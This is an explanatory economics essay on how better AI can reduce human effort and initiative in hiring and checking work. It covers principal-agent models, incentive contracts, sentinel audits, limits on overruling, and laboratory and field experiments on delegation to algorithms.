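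A firm could not avoid these rules, which are in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, by choosing a bias against the majority. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Confirms Title VII’s Standard Is the Same* (2025), the Supreme Court held unanimously that majority and minority plaintiffs must meet the same standard under Title VII.

*BiasLab* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk. Once the Act's duties for such systems apply, they will require human oversight to reduce risks to fundamental rights. Gaudeul and colleagues also point to the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. This also restricts replacement and unreliable AI in hiring, because the AI makes the final decision in both. Leaving the decision to the manager avoids that problem,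 but an AI designed to discriminate would create the risk that the oversight is meant to reduce.

Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, argue that biased hiring AI can harm the autonomy of the person deciding as well as the applicants. They want regulation to cover intentional harms. Using an antagonistic AI to get the manager to put in effort, by making the alternative unpleasant, would be an intentional attempt to influence him, even if he knew how it worked.

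In a milder version, the AI would favour applicants who are inconvenient for the manager for reasons unrelated to race, sex or another protected characteristic. It might recommend people who need months of training, so that he has a reason to look for someone experienced. This would avoid the clearest legal objection, provided that the need for training was not a stand-in for a protected characteristic, but it would still mean passing over better applicants on purpose. Athey's unbiased AI is easier to defend, because it recommends the people the firm ought to hire, and the manager's displeasure is a side effect.

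## Which assumptions the result needs

In Athey and colleagues' model, a better AI can lower the owner's payoff because it leads the manager to investigate less. This drop in effort depends on three assumptions: the manager knows how reliable the AI is, the owner cannot pay him for his effort, and she cannot credibly promise to let his choice stand when the AI has found a better one. In many organisations at least one of these assumptions is false, and the harm can then shrink, disappear or get worse.

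### A manager who misjudges the AI

Suppose the AI has the right to decide, B = b = 1 and effort costs e²/2. If the manager believes that the AI's reliability is Ê, his effort is 1 − Ê and the owner gets

E + (1 − E)(1 − Ê)α.

If his belief about the AI doesn't change, her payoff rises with E, so improving the AI can harm her only if he notices the improvement. Suppose α = 0.8 and the AI is informed half the time. If he knows how often it is informed, she gets 0.70, compared with 0.80 without an AI. If he thinks it is informed 75% of the time, he does half as much research as he would with the correct belief, and she gets only 0.60. If he thinks it is informed 25% of the time, she gets 0.80, the same as without an AI.

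*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* seems to contradict this. In that model, a better AI never reduces what a worker and the AI produce together if the worker judges it correctly, and can do so only if the worker overrates it. The worker has a fixed number of hours, C, to divide among projects. Each project takes t₀ hours to set up. The AI then attempts it and fails with probability p, and the worker spends t hours on review, which corrects a failure with probability 1 − exp(−t). The worker wants as many successful projects as possible and so maximises

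C[1 − p·exp(−t)] / (t + t₀).

A longer review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. If p is at most 1/(1 + t₀), the worker should not review at all. Otherwise, the best t satisfies t + t₀ + 1 = exp(t)/p. The table shows the results for 100 hours and a set-up time of one hour.

| AI's true error rate | Error rate the worker expects | Hours of review per project | Projects attempted | Projects that succeed |
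|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.15 | 47 | 31.8 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.81 | 55 | 35.6 |
| 80% | 50% | 0 | 100 | 20.0 |
| 80% | 100% | 1.15 | 47 | 34.7 |

A worker who greatly overrates the AI stops reviewing and achieves less than they would without it. A worker who thinks the AI is useless still gains from it, but less than one who judges it correctly.

The two models give different results for accurate beliefs partly because they measure different people's payoffs. In one, the measure is the number of successful projects, which is also what the worker tries to maximise. When the AI improves, the worker could get more successes with the same review time, and will change that time only to get even more. Athey and colleagues measure the owner's payoff, but the manager chooses his effort to suit himself.

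The models also differ in what people do with the effort they save. The worker spends every hour saved on another project, which adds to the total. The hiring manager does less, and the owner gains nothing from the time he saves. If he used it to fill other vacancies, the owner would recover some of her loss.

The conflict returns when *The Scaling Paradox* counts the firm's profit, because the firm pays for the AI on every project and the worker does not. If output falls as the AI improves because the worker overrates it, profit falls even faster. Some underrating can help the firm, because the worker then reviews longer and starts fewer projects. If the AI's cost per project is a tenth of what a success earns, the firm does best with a worker who expects an error rate of 67% when the true rate is 60%.

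A worker with correct beliefs about the AI can still delegate badly if he and the institution value mistakes differently. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who knows the AI's success rate and chooses whether to do a task himself or delegate it, and how carefully to check the result. In one of the paper's illustrations, he succeeds 75% of the time without AI, and succeeding instead of failing is worth 14 to him and 26 to the institution. Suppose that doing the task himself lowers his payoff by 1 and the institution's by only 0.3, and that he never checks the AI's work because he cannot spot its errors.

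He delegates if 14 times the drop in the success rate is less than 1, which happens once the AI succeeds more than about 68% of the time. If the AI improves from 67% to 68%, he therefore switches from doing every task himself to delegating every task. The institution then loses 26 × 0.07 − 0.3 = 1.52 per task, and it stays worse off than without AI until the AI's success rate reaches about 74%. As in the earlier example with a fixed cost of attention, a small improvement causes a sudden loss. Huang and colleagues also find that AI can make workers more valuable to the institution if they are good at checking.

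### Knowing where the AI fails

People may misjudge an AI for a long time because its performance varies between tasks and a new version may replace it within months. *The Scaling Paradox* adds that people often learn whether the AI was right only when they follow it. It cites a 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR in which experienced programmers believed AI had saved them time, although they finished their tasks 19% more slowly with it.

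Even an accurate average can mislead users about an AI's reliability. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares an AI's knowledge to a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The pylons are questions the AI can answer, and the planks between them sag more over longer gaps. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. A person who can tolerate an average of 6 would wrongly trust the bridge based on the published average of 5. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but people still spend 80% of the walk on the longer ones.

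If people can see the pylons, they can cross the short spans and avoid the long ones. Gans shows that an AI too unreliable to use blindly can then be worth having. The same knowledge has a more dramatic effect in the hiring model, where the manager has to choose his effort before he learns whether the AI has found anything. A fast AI could report first. If it has found the owner's favourite, the firm hires that person and the manager does no research. If it has found nothing, nobody will overrule him, so he works as hard as he would without an AI. With e₀ for that effort, the owner gets

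EB + (1 − E)e₀αB,

which never falls as E rises. With α = 0.8, b = B = 1 and E = 0.5, she gets 0.90 instead of 0.70. The harm from a better AI therefore needs a further condition, that the manager cannot wait to see whether the AI has failed.

Waiting works only if the AI reliably reports when it has found nothing. If it gives a wrong answer with the same confidence as a right one, someone has to check every answer, and the owner has to give that person an incentive to check.

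### What a bonus can and cannot restore

Athey and colleagues adopt the assumption that the owner cannot motivate the manager with money. Aghion and Tirole relax it for the case with two serious applicants, where α equals β. The manager gets a bonus w if the firm earns the full profit B, and the bonus is worth u(w) to him. If u(w) is less than b, he still proposes his own favourite, but with probability α this is also the owner's favourite and he gets the bonus. His reward for being informed when the owner is not therefore rises from b to b + αu(w). If u(w) is at least b, he always proposes the owner's favourite. The owner never sets the bonus just below this level, because a slightly larger one would make him always propose her favourite.

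The bonus also gives him more real authority. He is informed more often, while she investigates less because she keeps only B − w of the profit. Aghion and Tirole use this to explain why General Electric's head office in the 1980s managed its mature businesses largely through budgets and bonuses but was closely involved in high-tech ones, whose performance was harder to measure.

When an AI takes the owner's place, the bonus no longer makes overruling rarer, because the AI's reliability doesn't depend on the owner's share of the profit. She also has to pay the bonus when the AI finds the right applicant without the manager's help. Suppose that α = β = 1, b = 1, B = 10 and effort costs e²/2. Without an AI, the manager always finds someone and the owner gets 10. With an AI that is informed half the time, his effort falls to 0.5, the firm fills the post in 75% of cases and she gets 7.5. A bonus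 of 1 restores his full effort, but she pays it every time and gets 9. The bonus recovers more than half of the loss, but she is still better off without the AI.

If the AI is informed 75% of the time, a bonus isn't worth offering. The manager's research matters in only a quarter of cases, so each unit of bonus would bring her about 0.63 in extra profit and cost about 0.81. She gets 8.1 without a bonus.

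### Why paying for accuracy becomes so expensive

The same problem affects people who check an AI's work. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, described it as the human-AI contracting paradox, in which an organisation must pay people more to keep checking an AI as the AI becomes more reliable.

Suppose an AI processes files and gets each one wrong with probability p. A worker who checks with effort e finds and corrects an error with probability e, at a personal cost of e²/2 dollars per file. The firm can see only whether the finished file is correct, and pays R dollars if it is. A file is correct with probability 1 − p(1 − e), so a little more effort raises the worker's expected pay by Rp per unit and costs him e. He therefore chooses e = Rp, and to sustain an effort of e the firm must set

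R = e/p.

Its expected payment per file is e/p − e(1 − e), which grows roughly in proportion to 1/p. The table shows the cost of keeping effort at 0.8. The worker's own cost for that effort is 32 cents per file, whatever the AI's error rate.

| AI's error rate | Bonus per correct file | Expected pay per file | Pay per error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $4 | $3.84 | $24 |
| 10% | $8 | $7.84 | $98 |
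| 1% | $80 | $79.84 | $9,980 |
| 0.1% | $800 | $799.84 | $999,800 |

If the AI gets 1% of files wrong, a worker who checks nothing still gets the bonus for 99% of them. Checking raises this only to 99.8%, so nearly all of his bonus pay is for files the AI got right.

According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a firm in this position may rationally delay adopting a better AI, accept occasional failures without human checks, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

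The paradox depends on the rule that pay cannot fall below zero. A fine of $80 for each wrong file would give the worker the same incentive as a bonus of $80 for each correct one. At an error rate of 1%, he would pay an average of 16 cents per file in fines, so a fixed wage of 48 cents per file would cover the fines and his effort. But at an error rate of 0.1%, the fine would have to be $800, far more than someone earning so little could usually afford.

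Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, show that the same limit on pay can make AI unprofitable for another reason. They assume that AI makes careless work much easier but careful work only slightly easier. Suppose a success earns the firm 10. Careful work always succeeds and costs the worker 4 in effort, while careless work succeeds half the time and costs him 2. Care therefore costs him an extra 2 and raises his chance of success from one half to one, so the firm must pay him 4 for each success to make care worthwhile. If AI cuts the two costs to 3.5 and 1, care costs an extra 2.5 and the firm must pay 5. Its profit falls from 6 to 5, although both kinds of work have become easier.

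### Cheaper ways to reward checking

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* extends the result to bonuses that depend on accuracy in more complicated ways, such as a prize for making few mistakes in a large batch. If a single payment rule has to keep people checking at every error rate p, pay must still grow without limit as p approaches zero, though it may grow only as fast as the logarithm of 1/p.

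A rule designed for one known error rate can be much cheaper. If the AI errs on 0.1% of files, an unchecked batch of 100,000 contains about 100 mistakes. If the firm offers the worker a $40,000 bonus for leaving at most 30 of them, his best response is an effort of about 0.78, and the firm pays 38 cents per file on average instead of $800. However, someone has to count the mistakes in all 100,000 files, and the rule fails when the AI improves. At an error rate of 0.025%, the worker would earn the bonus 86% of the time without checking anything.

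The firm could also pay only for corrections. At an error rate of 1%, a bonus of $80 for each AI error corrected gives the worker the same incentive as $80 for each correct file. But he earns it on only 0.8% of files, so the expected cost is 64 cents per file. The impossibility result does not cover this payment, because it depends on who got the file right as well as on whether it is right. The firm has to verify only the files he changed. But the bonus becomes larger and rarer as the AI improves. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would be $800, earned once in 1,250 files, which is unattractive to anyone who wants a steady income.

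*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proposes audits that avoid this drawback. The firm turns a small share ρ of the tasks into sentinel tasks, in which the AI's answer is deliberately wrong and the firm already knows the right one. The worker gets a bonus for each sentinel task he answers correctly. With the costs used above, his effort equals ρ times the bonus, whatever the AI's error rate on ordinary tasks. If 5% of files are sentinels, a bonus of $16 keeps effort at 0.8. The expected cost is again 64 cents per file, plus the cost of preparing the audits, but the worker now earns a bonus about once in 25 files.

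Checking may cost more than it is worth even when the cost is finite. At an error rate of 0.1%, 64 cents per file comes to $800 per ordinary error corrected. A firm that would lose less than $800 from an error should leave the files unchecked.

The audits also require that workers can't recognise the sentinel tasks before checking them. The firm can make sentinels by altering correct answers, but clumsy alterations may be easy to spot. It can also reuse real AI errors that people corrected in the past, which look more natural but are in limited supply. If workers can partly tell sentinels from ordinary tasks, their effort on an ordinary task depends on how likely they think it is to be a sentinel. If they put that probability at only 80% of its average, effort in the example falls from 0.8 to 0.64. If they can always tell, they check only the sentinels.

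In simulations, the method produced estimates as precise as those of the alternatives for roughly 80% less money with survey data and 70% less with protein data. The simulated workers responded to incentives as the model assumes, so these results do not show how real workers would respond.

An audit requires someone to know the right answer beforehand. The same requirement separates monitoring from initiative in Aghion and Tirole's argument. A firm can plant a false qualification in an application to see whether the manager notices it, but it can't test whether the manager finds the best applicant for a vacancy if nobody knows who that is. Audits are therefore better at sustaining checks of an AI's work than at sustaining an open-ended search for something it has missed.

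### Promising not to overrule

If the owner cannot pay for effort, she can try to make overruling rarer. Aghion and Tirole describe several ways to do this without giving away the right to decide, and each suggests a rule for when an AI may overrule a person.

One way for the owner to commit to investigating less is to supervise so many people that she has little time for each. In the earlier example with congruence of 0.9, if her cost is the square of her total effort, hiring a second manager for another vacancy raises each manager's effort by the same amount as doubling her cost of investigating did. Aghion and Tirole find that a firm should always be overloaded, meaning that its last employee would lower its profit if nobody changed their behaviour in response to the hire. A promise to spend the time playing golf would be cheaper, but nobody would believe it, because the owner would rather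 be working.

The equivalent rule for an AI would limit how many cases it handles. This limit is hard to make credible, because an AI that costs nothing to run can always examine another vacancy. If the manager doesn't know which vacancies the AI will examine, the limit has the same effect as making the AI less reliable. With α = 0.8, B = b = 1 and E = 0.7, using the AI for half the vacancies gives the owner an average of 0.688 if the manager doesn't know which ones, and 0.786 if he does. Both are below the 0.80 she would get without an AI.

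Urgency also makes a human boss less likely to overrule a subordinate. Aghion and Tirole consider a boss who can start investigating only after she receives a proposal, while the product loses value with every day of delay. The sooner the product will be obsolete, the less time she spends checking and the more likely she is to rubber-stamp the proposal. This effect disappears with an AI that answers in seconds, because its checking causes almost no delay.

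Contingent delegation, in which the owner can reverse the manager's decision only at a cost, is more promising. For an AI, the rule would be that it may not block a decision beforehand and may reverse it afterwards only if the expected gain exceeds the cost. Let π be the probability that a disagreement is important enough for this. If the manager doesn't know in advance which cases are important, his effort satisfies

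(1 − E)b + (1 − π)E(1 − β)b = g′(e).

If every case is important (π = 1), the human works as hard as he would if the AI had the right to decide, and if none is (π = 0), he works as hard as he would if he had that right himself. He therefore keeps most of his initiative if important cases are rare.

For example, suppose B = b = 1, β = 0.2, E = 0.5 and effort costs e²/2. In nine vacancies out of ten, the manager's favourite is worth 0.9 to the owner, but in the tenth that person is worth −1. The table leaves out the cost of reversing a decision.

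| Arrangement | Manager's effort | Owner's payoff | Manager's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.00 | 0.710 | 0.500 |
| AI overrules whenever it is informed | 0.50 | 0.678 | 0.225 |
| AI never overrules | 0.90 | 0.689 | 0.505 |
| AI overrules only to prevent a loss | 0.86 | 0.767 | 0.470 |
| AI reports first, manager searches only if it found nothing | 1.00 when needed | 0.855 | 0.350 |

The AI makes the owner worse off if it overrules the manager at every opportunity or if it never does. If it overrules him only to prevent a loss, she gains from having it, and he still works nearly as hard as when it never overrules him. She could not get this gain by making the AI less reliable instead, because at any reliability below 0.5, an AI that always or never overruled him would give her at most 0.710, which she can get without an AI.

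If reversing a decision lowers her payoff by 0.2, she doesn't need to promise anything, because before that loss she would gain only 0.1 by reversing an ordinary choice but 2 by reversing a harmful one. She has to reverse about 4% of decisions, which reduces her payoff from 0.767 to 0.758. A cheap AI doesn't weaken this commitment, because the loss comes from undoing the hire, not from finding the better applicant. The commitment fails if the software can cancel a job offer before anyone sends it, because reversal then doesn't lower her payoff.

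*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which a person decides when to take over from an AI and each handover has a cost. That cost has no benefit except to discourage repeated switching, because the AI follows a fixed policy and does not reduce its effort when it is likely to lose control. The cost of reversal helps the hiring firm only because the manager responds to the prospect of being overruled.

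When decisions are easy to reverse, the owner has to rely on a reputation for overruling people only in important matters, like Aghion and Tirole's patient superior. In the example, breaking this rule gains her 0.1 once, but if managers then expect the AI to overrule them whenever it is informed, she loses about 0.089 on every later vacancy. She keeps the rule if she values each vacancy more than about 53% as much as the one before it, as a firm that hires regularly probably does.

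A cheap AI makes this reputation more valuable because one system may affect thousands of decisions, so breaking the rule can discourage many people at once. It also makes the reputation harder to keep, since an owner with an AI is tempted to overrule managers every time it finds a better option, whereas a busy human boss often doesn't know of one. The managers must also be able to see whether the owner is keeping the rule, which means little if she can call any disagreement important. The rule is more credible if the firm decides in advance which disagreements count as important, records each time the AI overrules someone, and shows the manager evidence of the loss this prevented.

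### When these remedies beat a worse AI

If the AI serves the owner's interests and reliably recognises when it has found nothing, the best remedy is to let it report first, leaving aside workflows in which people decide before seeing its answer. People then work only on the cases the AI can't handle, and every improvement in the AI benefits the owner. This works even if β is 1, when giving people the right to decide would not motivate them. Recognising only some of the failures is still useful. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people can then focus their checks on the weak ones.

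If the AI's failures look like its successes and the firm can prepare cases with known answers, audits are better than a less reliable AI. Both expose people to more AI errors, but in an audit the firm knows about the error and can correct it before it does harm. A less reliable AI makes additional errors on real cases, and some get past the people checking.

A limit on overruling is most useful when nobody knows the right answer in advance and the manager cares about getting his way. It works only if serious disagreements are rare and recognisable, and if either reversal is difficult or people can see the firm's record.

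The argument for a less reliable AI therefore applies only to work where people can't tell when the AI has failed, the firm can't prepare convincing audits or reward corrections, and everyone wants the same outcome. Even then, reducing the AI's reliability helps only if it makes people much more attentive, as it can when being attentive at all takes a fixed amount of effort.

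## Experiments on authority, effort and delegation to AI

Economists have tested in the laboratory whether people investigate less when a human superior can overrule them. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a card game that measures who keeps the right to decide and how hard each side works. But research with AI has mostly examined whether people hand decisions to an AI or follow its advice, and only one of the experiments below measured how hard people work with AIs of different quality.

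### A card game with two investigators

In the game, a principal and an agent have to settle on one of 36 cards. One card lies face up and pays each of them 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one is the principal's favourite, one is the agent's, and 33 pay nothing, so a blind pick is worse than the safe 10 points.

The principal first decides whether to keep the right to choose a card or give it irrevocably to the agent. Each player then chooses an effort from 0 to 100, in steps of five, which is their percentage chance of learning every card's value. An effort of E costs 25(E/100)² points, so a 50% chance costs 6.25 points and certainty costs 25. Finally, the player without the right to choose recommends a card to the other, who makes the choice.

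A player's own favourite pays that player 40 points. The other player's favourite pays either 20 or 35, depending on the treatment. Net of the safe 10 points, a payoff of 35 means a congruence of 25/30, or 0.83, and a payoff of 20 means 10/30, or 0.33.

Most of the players were students in Zurich, who played ten rounds with changing partners. Including the control experiments, 504 people took part. In nearly all sessions, agents chose an effort level for having the right to decide and one for not having it, before learning which applied. Fehr and colleagues could therefore compare the same people's effort with and without that right.

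| α | β | Predicted payoff if principal keeps the right / delegates | Actual payoff if she kept the right / delegated | Cases in which she delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.83 | 20.1 / 17.2 | 18.3 / 17.6 | 16.3% |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 20.1 / 17.3 | 19.0 / 15.0 | 13.9% |
| 0.83 | 0.83 | 23.3 / 24.0 | 19.1 / 24.9 | 35.5% |
| 0.83 | 0.33 | 23.3 / 25.6 | 18.4 / 26.6 | 42.7% |

Players with the right to decide behaved much as the model assumes. When informed, they chose their own favourite at least 97% of the time. When uninformed, they accepted the other side's recommendation at least 94% of the time, so real authority passed to whoever was informed.

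### Why principals kept the right to decide

When α was 0.83, a principal who cared only about her expected points would always have delegated. Principals actually delegated in 35.5% of cases in one treatment and 42.7% in the other, although those who delegated earned about 30% and 45% more, respectively, than those who didn't.

Fehr and colleagues asked the principals how hard they expected the agents to work in each case. Judging by these answers, 68% of the decisions to keep the right to decide in one treatment and 92% in the other lowered the principal's expected payoff, so the principals had not simply underestimated the agents. Practice didn't solve the problem either. In a longer version with 50 rounds and a larger gain from delegating, principals still delegated in only 56.5% of cases in the second half.

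Fehr and colleagues suggest that principals dislike being overruled. When a principal delegated and the agent chose his own favourite card, she earned the same whether she had learned nothing or had found her own favourite. But principals who had found their favourite and saw the agent pass it over were roughly 20 percentage points less likely to delegate in the next round. In a survey, informed principals also rated the outcome lower, at 4.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.0 for uninformed principals.

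In a control experiment, participants without the right to decide were barred from investigating or making recommendations, so no one could be overruled. Principals delegated in 67% of cases, compared with 41% in a similar treatment without the ban, even though delegating paid better when there was no ban.

The dislike may come from regret. Principals worked less when they delegated than when they kept the right to decide. So a principal who delegates and still becomes informed can infer that she would also have been informed if she had kept that right, and could have chosen her own favourite. Fehr and colleagues measured aversion to regret by offering players small gambles. In the treatments where delegation was profitable, principals were 12% less likely to delegate for each additional gamble they refused.

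The evidence that people dislike being overruled comes from comparing overruled and uninformed principals while holding their earnings from the card constant. The evidence that regret is the reason is weaker, because people can refuse a gamble for other reasons.

Some people also like to be in charge for its own sake. Principals kept the right to decide in a third of cases even when nobody could overrule them. Freundt, Herz and Kopp found in *Choosing (not) to choose* that most people value making a choice themselves even when it brings no practical benefit, though a substantial minority would rather not choose.

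### How hard agents worked

The right to decide affected effort more than the model predicts. The table shows the agents' average effort on a scale from 0 to 100.

| α | β | Without the right: predicted | Without the right: actual | Choices of zero effort | With the right: predicted | With the right: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.83 | 25 | 22.8 | 39% | 45 | 68.1 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 25 | 14.3 | 49% | 55 | 68.3 |
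| 0.83 | 0.83 | 35 | 26.5 | 29% | 45 | 58.7 |
| 0.83 | 0.33 | 35 | 17.3 | 50% | 55 | 65.1 |

Having the right to decide raised the agents' effort by 32 to 54 points, compared with the 10 to 30 points predicted by the model. Principals also worked harder than predicted when they had the right and less hard than predicted when they had given it away.

Between about 30% and 50% of agents' effort choices were zero when they did not hold the decision right. Self-interest is a poor explanation for this, because the first five points of effort cost the agent only 0.06 points and bring in about 0.6 points on average if the principal is informed 60% of the time. Many of the zeros came from people who never made any effort as subordinates, while a smaller group worked harder than was profitable.

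Regret could explain both extremes. A subordinate who finds his favourite card and is then overruled has wasted his effort, and he can avoid that disappointment by not looking. A player who has the right to decide but learns nothing may regret not having tried harder. Players who refused more gambles were more likely to choose zero effort as subordinates, and there was weaker evidence that they were more likely to work too hard when they had the right to decide.

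Resentment towards the principal seems a less likely explanation, because agents worked about as hard when a computer assigned the decision right at random as when a principal chose who had it. This control experiment set α and β both to 0.83.

Despite these deviations, Fehr and colleagues consider the model very useful because its main comparative predictions held. Whoever held the decision right worked harder, delegation raised the agent's effort and lowered the principal's, and principals delegated more often when doing so was profitable. The model predicts the direction of these changes but not their size.

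The effort of agents without the decision right fits the model less well. The model predicts that they work harder when α is high, because the principal then investigates less, and that β has no effect on their effort. In the experiment, their effort varied more clearly with β than with α. It averaged 14.3 and 17.3 when the principal's favourite was worth little to them, and 22.8 and 26.5 when it was worth nearly as much as their own.

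Herz and Zihlmann (2024) tested this with the same card game in *Perceived Legitimacy and Motivation Effects of Authority*. They lowered only the agent's payoff from the principal's favourite option, which left the financial reward for a subordinate's effort unchanged. Agents then considered it less legitimate for the principal to keep the right to decide, and those without that right worked about 7% less. The agents whose view of the arrangement worsened most also tended to reduce their effort most.

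This may explain why assigning the decision right at random made no difference in Fehr and colleagues' control experiment. They tried it only where the principal and the agent would each lose the same small amount if the other chose, so agents had little reason to think it unfair for the principal to decide.

### When the agent's findings help someone else overrule him

Sloof and von Siemens (2015), in *Decision Initiation, Decision Implementation, and the Allocation of Decision Rights*, tested a simpler version of the 1997 model and found that subordinates also searched less in it. A manager and a worker choose one of three projects, of which one is best for the manager, one is best for the worker, and one is bad for both. Only the worker can investigate, at a cost of 5 points, and the manager learns everything the worker finds.

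When workers had the right to decide, 96% of them investigated. When the manager kept that right, about 31% did. If the bad project would seriously hurt the worker, the shares were 99% and about 75%. The manager in this game can overrule the worker only by using what the worker has found. A hiring manager whose interview notes feed the AI that may overrule him is in a similar position to the worker. That gives him an additional reason to do less research, which Athey and colleagues' model leaves out because their AI learns independently of him.

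In a second version, workers also had to carry out the chosen project and set their effort from 0 to 10. When a fully informed manager had chosen her own favourite, they put in an average of 5.0 to 6.3. Their average effort on the same project was 8.9 to 9.1 when they had chosen it themselves for lack of information about the others.

Athey and colleagues' model ends when the firm hires someone. In practice, a manager may then have to train a recruit he didn't want, and he could do it badly. The workers seem to have been punishing managers who used their power selfishly, so they might react differently to a decision made by software.

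### What this implies for an AI in the principal's place

If people react to an AI as they did to human principals, an organisation that lets the AI decide will lose more initiative than the theory predicts. This could change who should have the right to decide.

Suppose an AI that is informed half the time replaces the principal's own research in the treatment where α and β are both 0.83. According to the model, the agent's effort would be 30 if the AI decided and 35 if the agent decided. The principal would gain 18.75 points above the safe 10 in the first case and 18.5 in the second, so she should narrowly prefer the AI. But agents actually chose efforts of 26.5 when they lacked authority and 58.7 when they had it. With those efforts, she would gain more by letting the agent decide, 20.9 points compared with 18.3 under the AI.

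Those agents were responding to human principals, whom they expected to be informed 59% of the time with the right to decide and 29% without it. If we use the model's formulas to adjust both efforts to an AI that is informed 50% of the time with or without the right, the principal gets 19.0 when the AI decides and 19.8 when the agent does, so the agent should still have the right.

The experiment suggests that a more reliable AI may be less harmful than theory predicts, because people reduce their own effort less in response. In theory, an agent without the right to decide should reduce his effort by 6 points when he expects the principal's effort to rise by 10 points. The agents in the experiment reduced theirs by only 1.6 points.

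With a response this weak, a better AI could raise the owner's payoff instead of lowering it. In the earlier example with α at 0.8, raising the AI's reliability from 0.2 to 0.3 cut the manager's effort from 0.8 to 0.7 and lowered the owner's payoff. If his effort fell by only 1.6/6 as much, to about 0.773, her payoff would rise from 0.712 to 0.733.

These results suggest that people care a lot about whether they have the final decision but respond less to how often someone will overrule them. The second result is less certain because the agents' expectations were guesses about another person, and Fehr and colleagues didn't pay the agents for accuracy. Careless guesses would make the response look weaker than it was. People who know an AI's error rate may respond to it more strongly.

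### Handing decisions to an algorithm

In experiments on AI, participants often decide whether to delegate. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, and measured how willing the same participants were to delegate to an AI and to another person. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew that the AI or the other person performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI.

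Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that reluctance to use algorithms may come less from distrust of AI than from a general wish to make one's own decisions. This fits the behaviour of Fehr and colleagues' principals. It also suggests that an owner choosing between an AI and a manager may favour the AI too often, if she minds giving up control to an AI less than to a manager. The experiments do not show whether a person who loses a decision to an AI then works less.

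*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) varied whether people could override the algorithm. The 300 participants ran firms in markets with two competitors. The firm with the lower price sold to all 60 simulated buyers, who would pay up to 4, and firms charging the same price split the market.

The participants played five games of many rounds each. One group set its own prices. A second group could hand over all pricing to an algorithm at the start of each game, and a third could use the same algorithm as an adviser and override it in any round. The algorithm charged 4 for as long as both firms did. If either firm charged a different price, the algorithm charged 1 until both firms had charged 1 in the same round, then returned to 4.

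| | Binding algorithm | Algorithm with override |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of participants who used it | 53% | 82% |
| Profit per round for each firm when both used it | 120 | 69 |
| Average market price in the final game | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The right to override made people much more willing to use the algorithm but removed most of its value to the firms. When both firms gave up control, they always charged 4. Firms that kept control often undercut the recommended price, then didn't raise their prices again when the algorithm recommended it. By the final game, the average price was about 3.1 in the group without an algorithm, higher than in either group with one. Buyers benefited when firms departed from the algorithm's recommendations, because it was designed to maximise profit and had learned to keep prices high.

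Adoption was highest in the group whose members overrode the algorithm and earned little from it, so an owner who counts how many employees use an AI could misjudge its value. The experiment does not test the loss of initiative, because the participants had nothing to investigate and each worked for their own profit.

### Inspectors who ignored better predictions

A field study shows a similar problem when employees have the final decision. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a pilot in a city department that inspects restaurants. The department drew up lists of restaurants to inspect, as described in an earlier version of the paper (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022). Some came from the inspectors' own rankings, some from each restaurant's average number of past violations, and some from a more sophisticated algorithm that also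 used data from the review site Yelp.

The restaurants that the algorithms picked had over 50% more violations than those the inspectors picked. Most of this gain came from using past records, since the simple average did nearly as well as the sophisticated algorithm. But the inspectors were only half as likely to visit restaurants picked by an algorithm as those they picked themselves, so the department lost much of the benefit.

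Glaeser and colleagues looked for good reasons to override the algorithms. They found little evidence that by overriding them the inspectors saved travel time, caught up on overdue inspections or focused on more serious violations or more popular restaurants. A general aversion to algorithms is unlikely to explain the overrides, because the department had not explicitly told the inspectors where the recommendations came from.

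In Athey and colleagues' model, a person who has learned nothing follows the AI. Fehr and colleagues' players behaved this way because they saw 35 identical cards and knew they had no information about them. An inspector without good evidence about a restaurant may still have a rule of thumb, and some evidence from the pilot suggests that inspectors rejected recommendations that conflicted with their rules of thumb. If people mistake such rules for knowledge, leaving them the final decision does more harm than the model predicts.

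The inspectors had the final decision throughout, so the study can't show what would have happened if the algorithm had decided. Other departments offered no comparison either, because all 29 that Glaeser and colleagues interviewed gave their inspectors considerable freedom to set priorities.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested whether people work less when they have a better AI. He hired 181 professional recruiters, mostly in the United States, to assess 44 job applications each. They judged whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers.

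Three groups of recruiters had AIs that were right 100%, about 85% and about 75% of the time, and a fourth group had no AI. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and tried it out on eight applications, with feedback, before the main task. They always made the final decision. They had to click on an application's sections to read most of it, so Dell'Acqua could measure their effort by their clicks as well as their time.

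Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application than those with the 85% AI, clicked on more sections and followed the AI less often. The difference in time was clearer than the difference in clicks. Recruiters with the 75% AI also assessed applicants more accurately. This difference was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that included the recruiters' confidence, but not when Dell'Acqua counted only whether each decision was right or wrong. The evidence that the better AI reduced effort is stronger than the evidence that it led to worse decisions.

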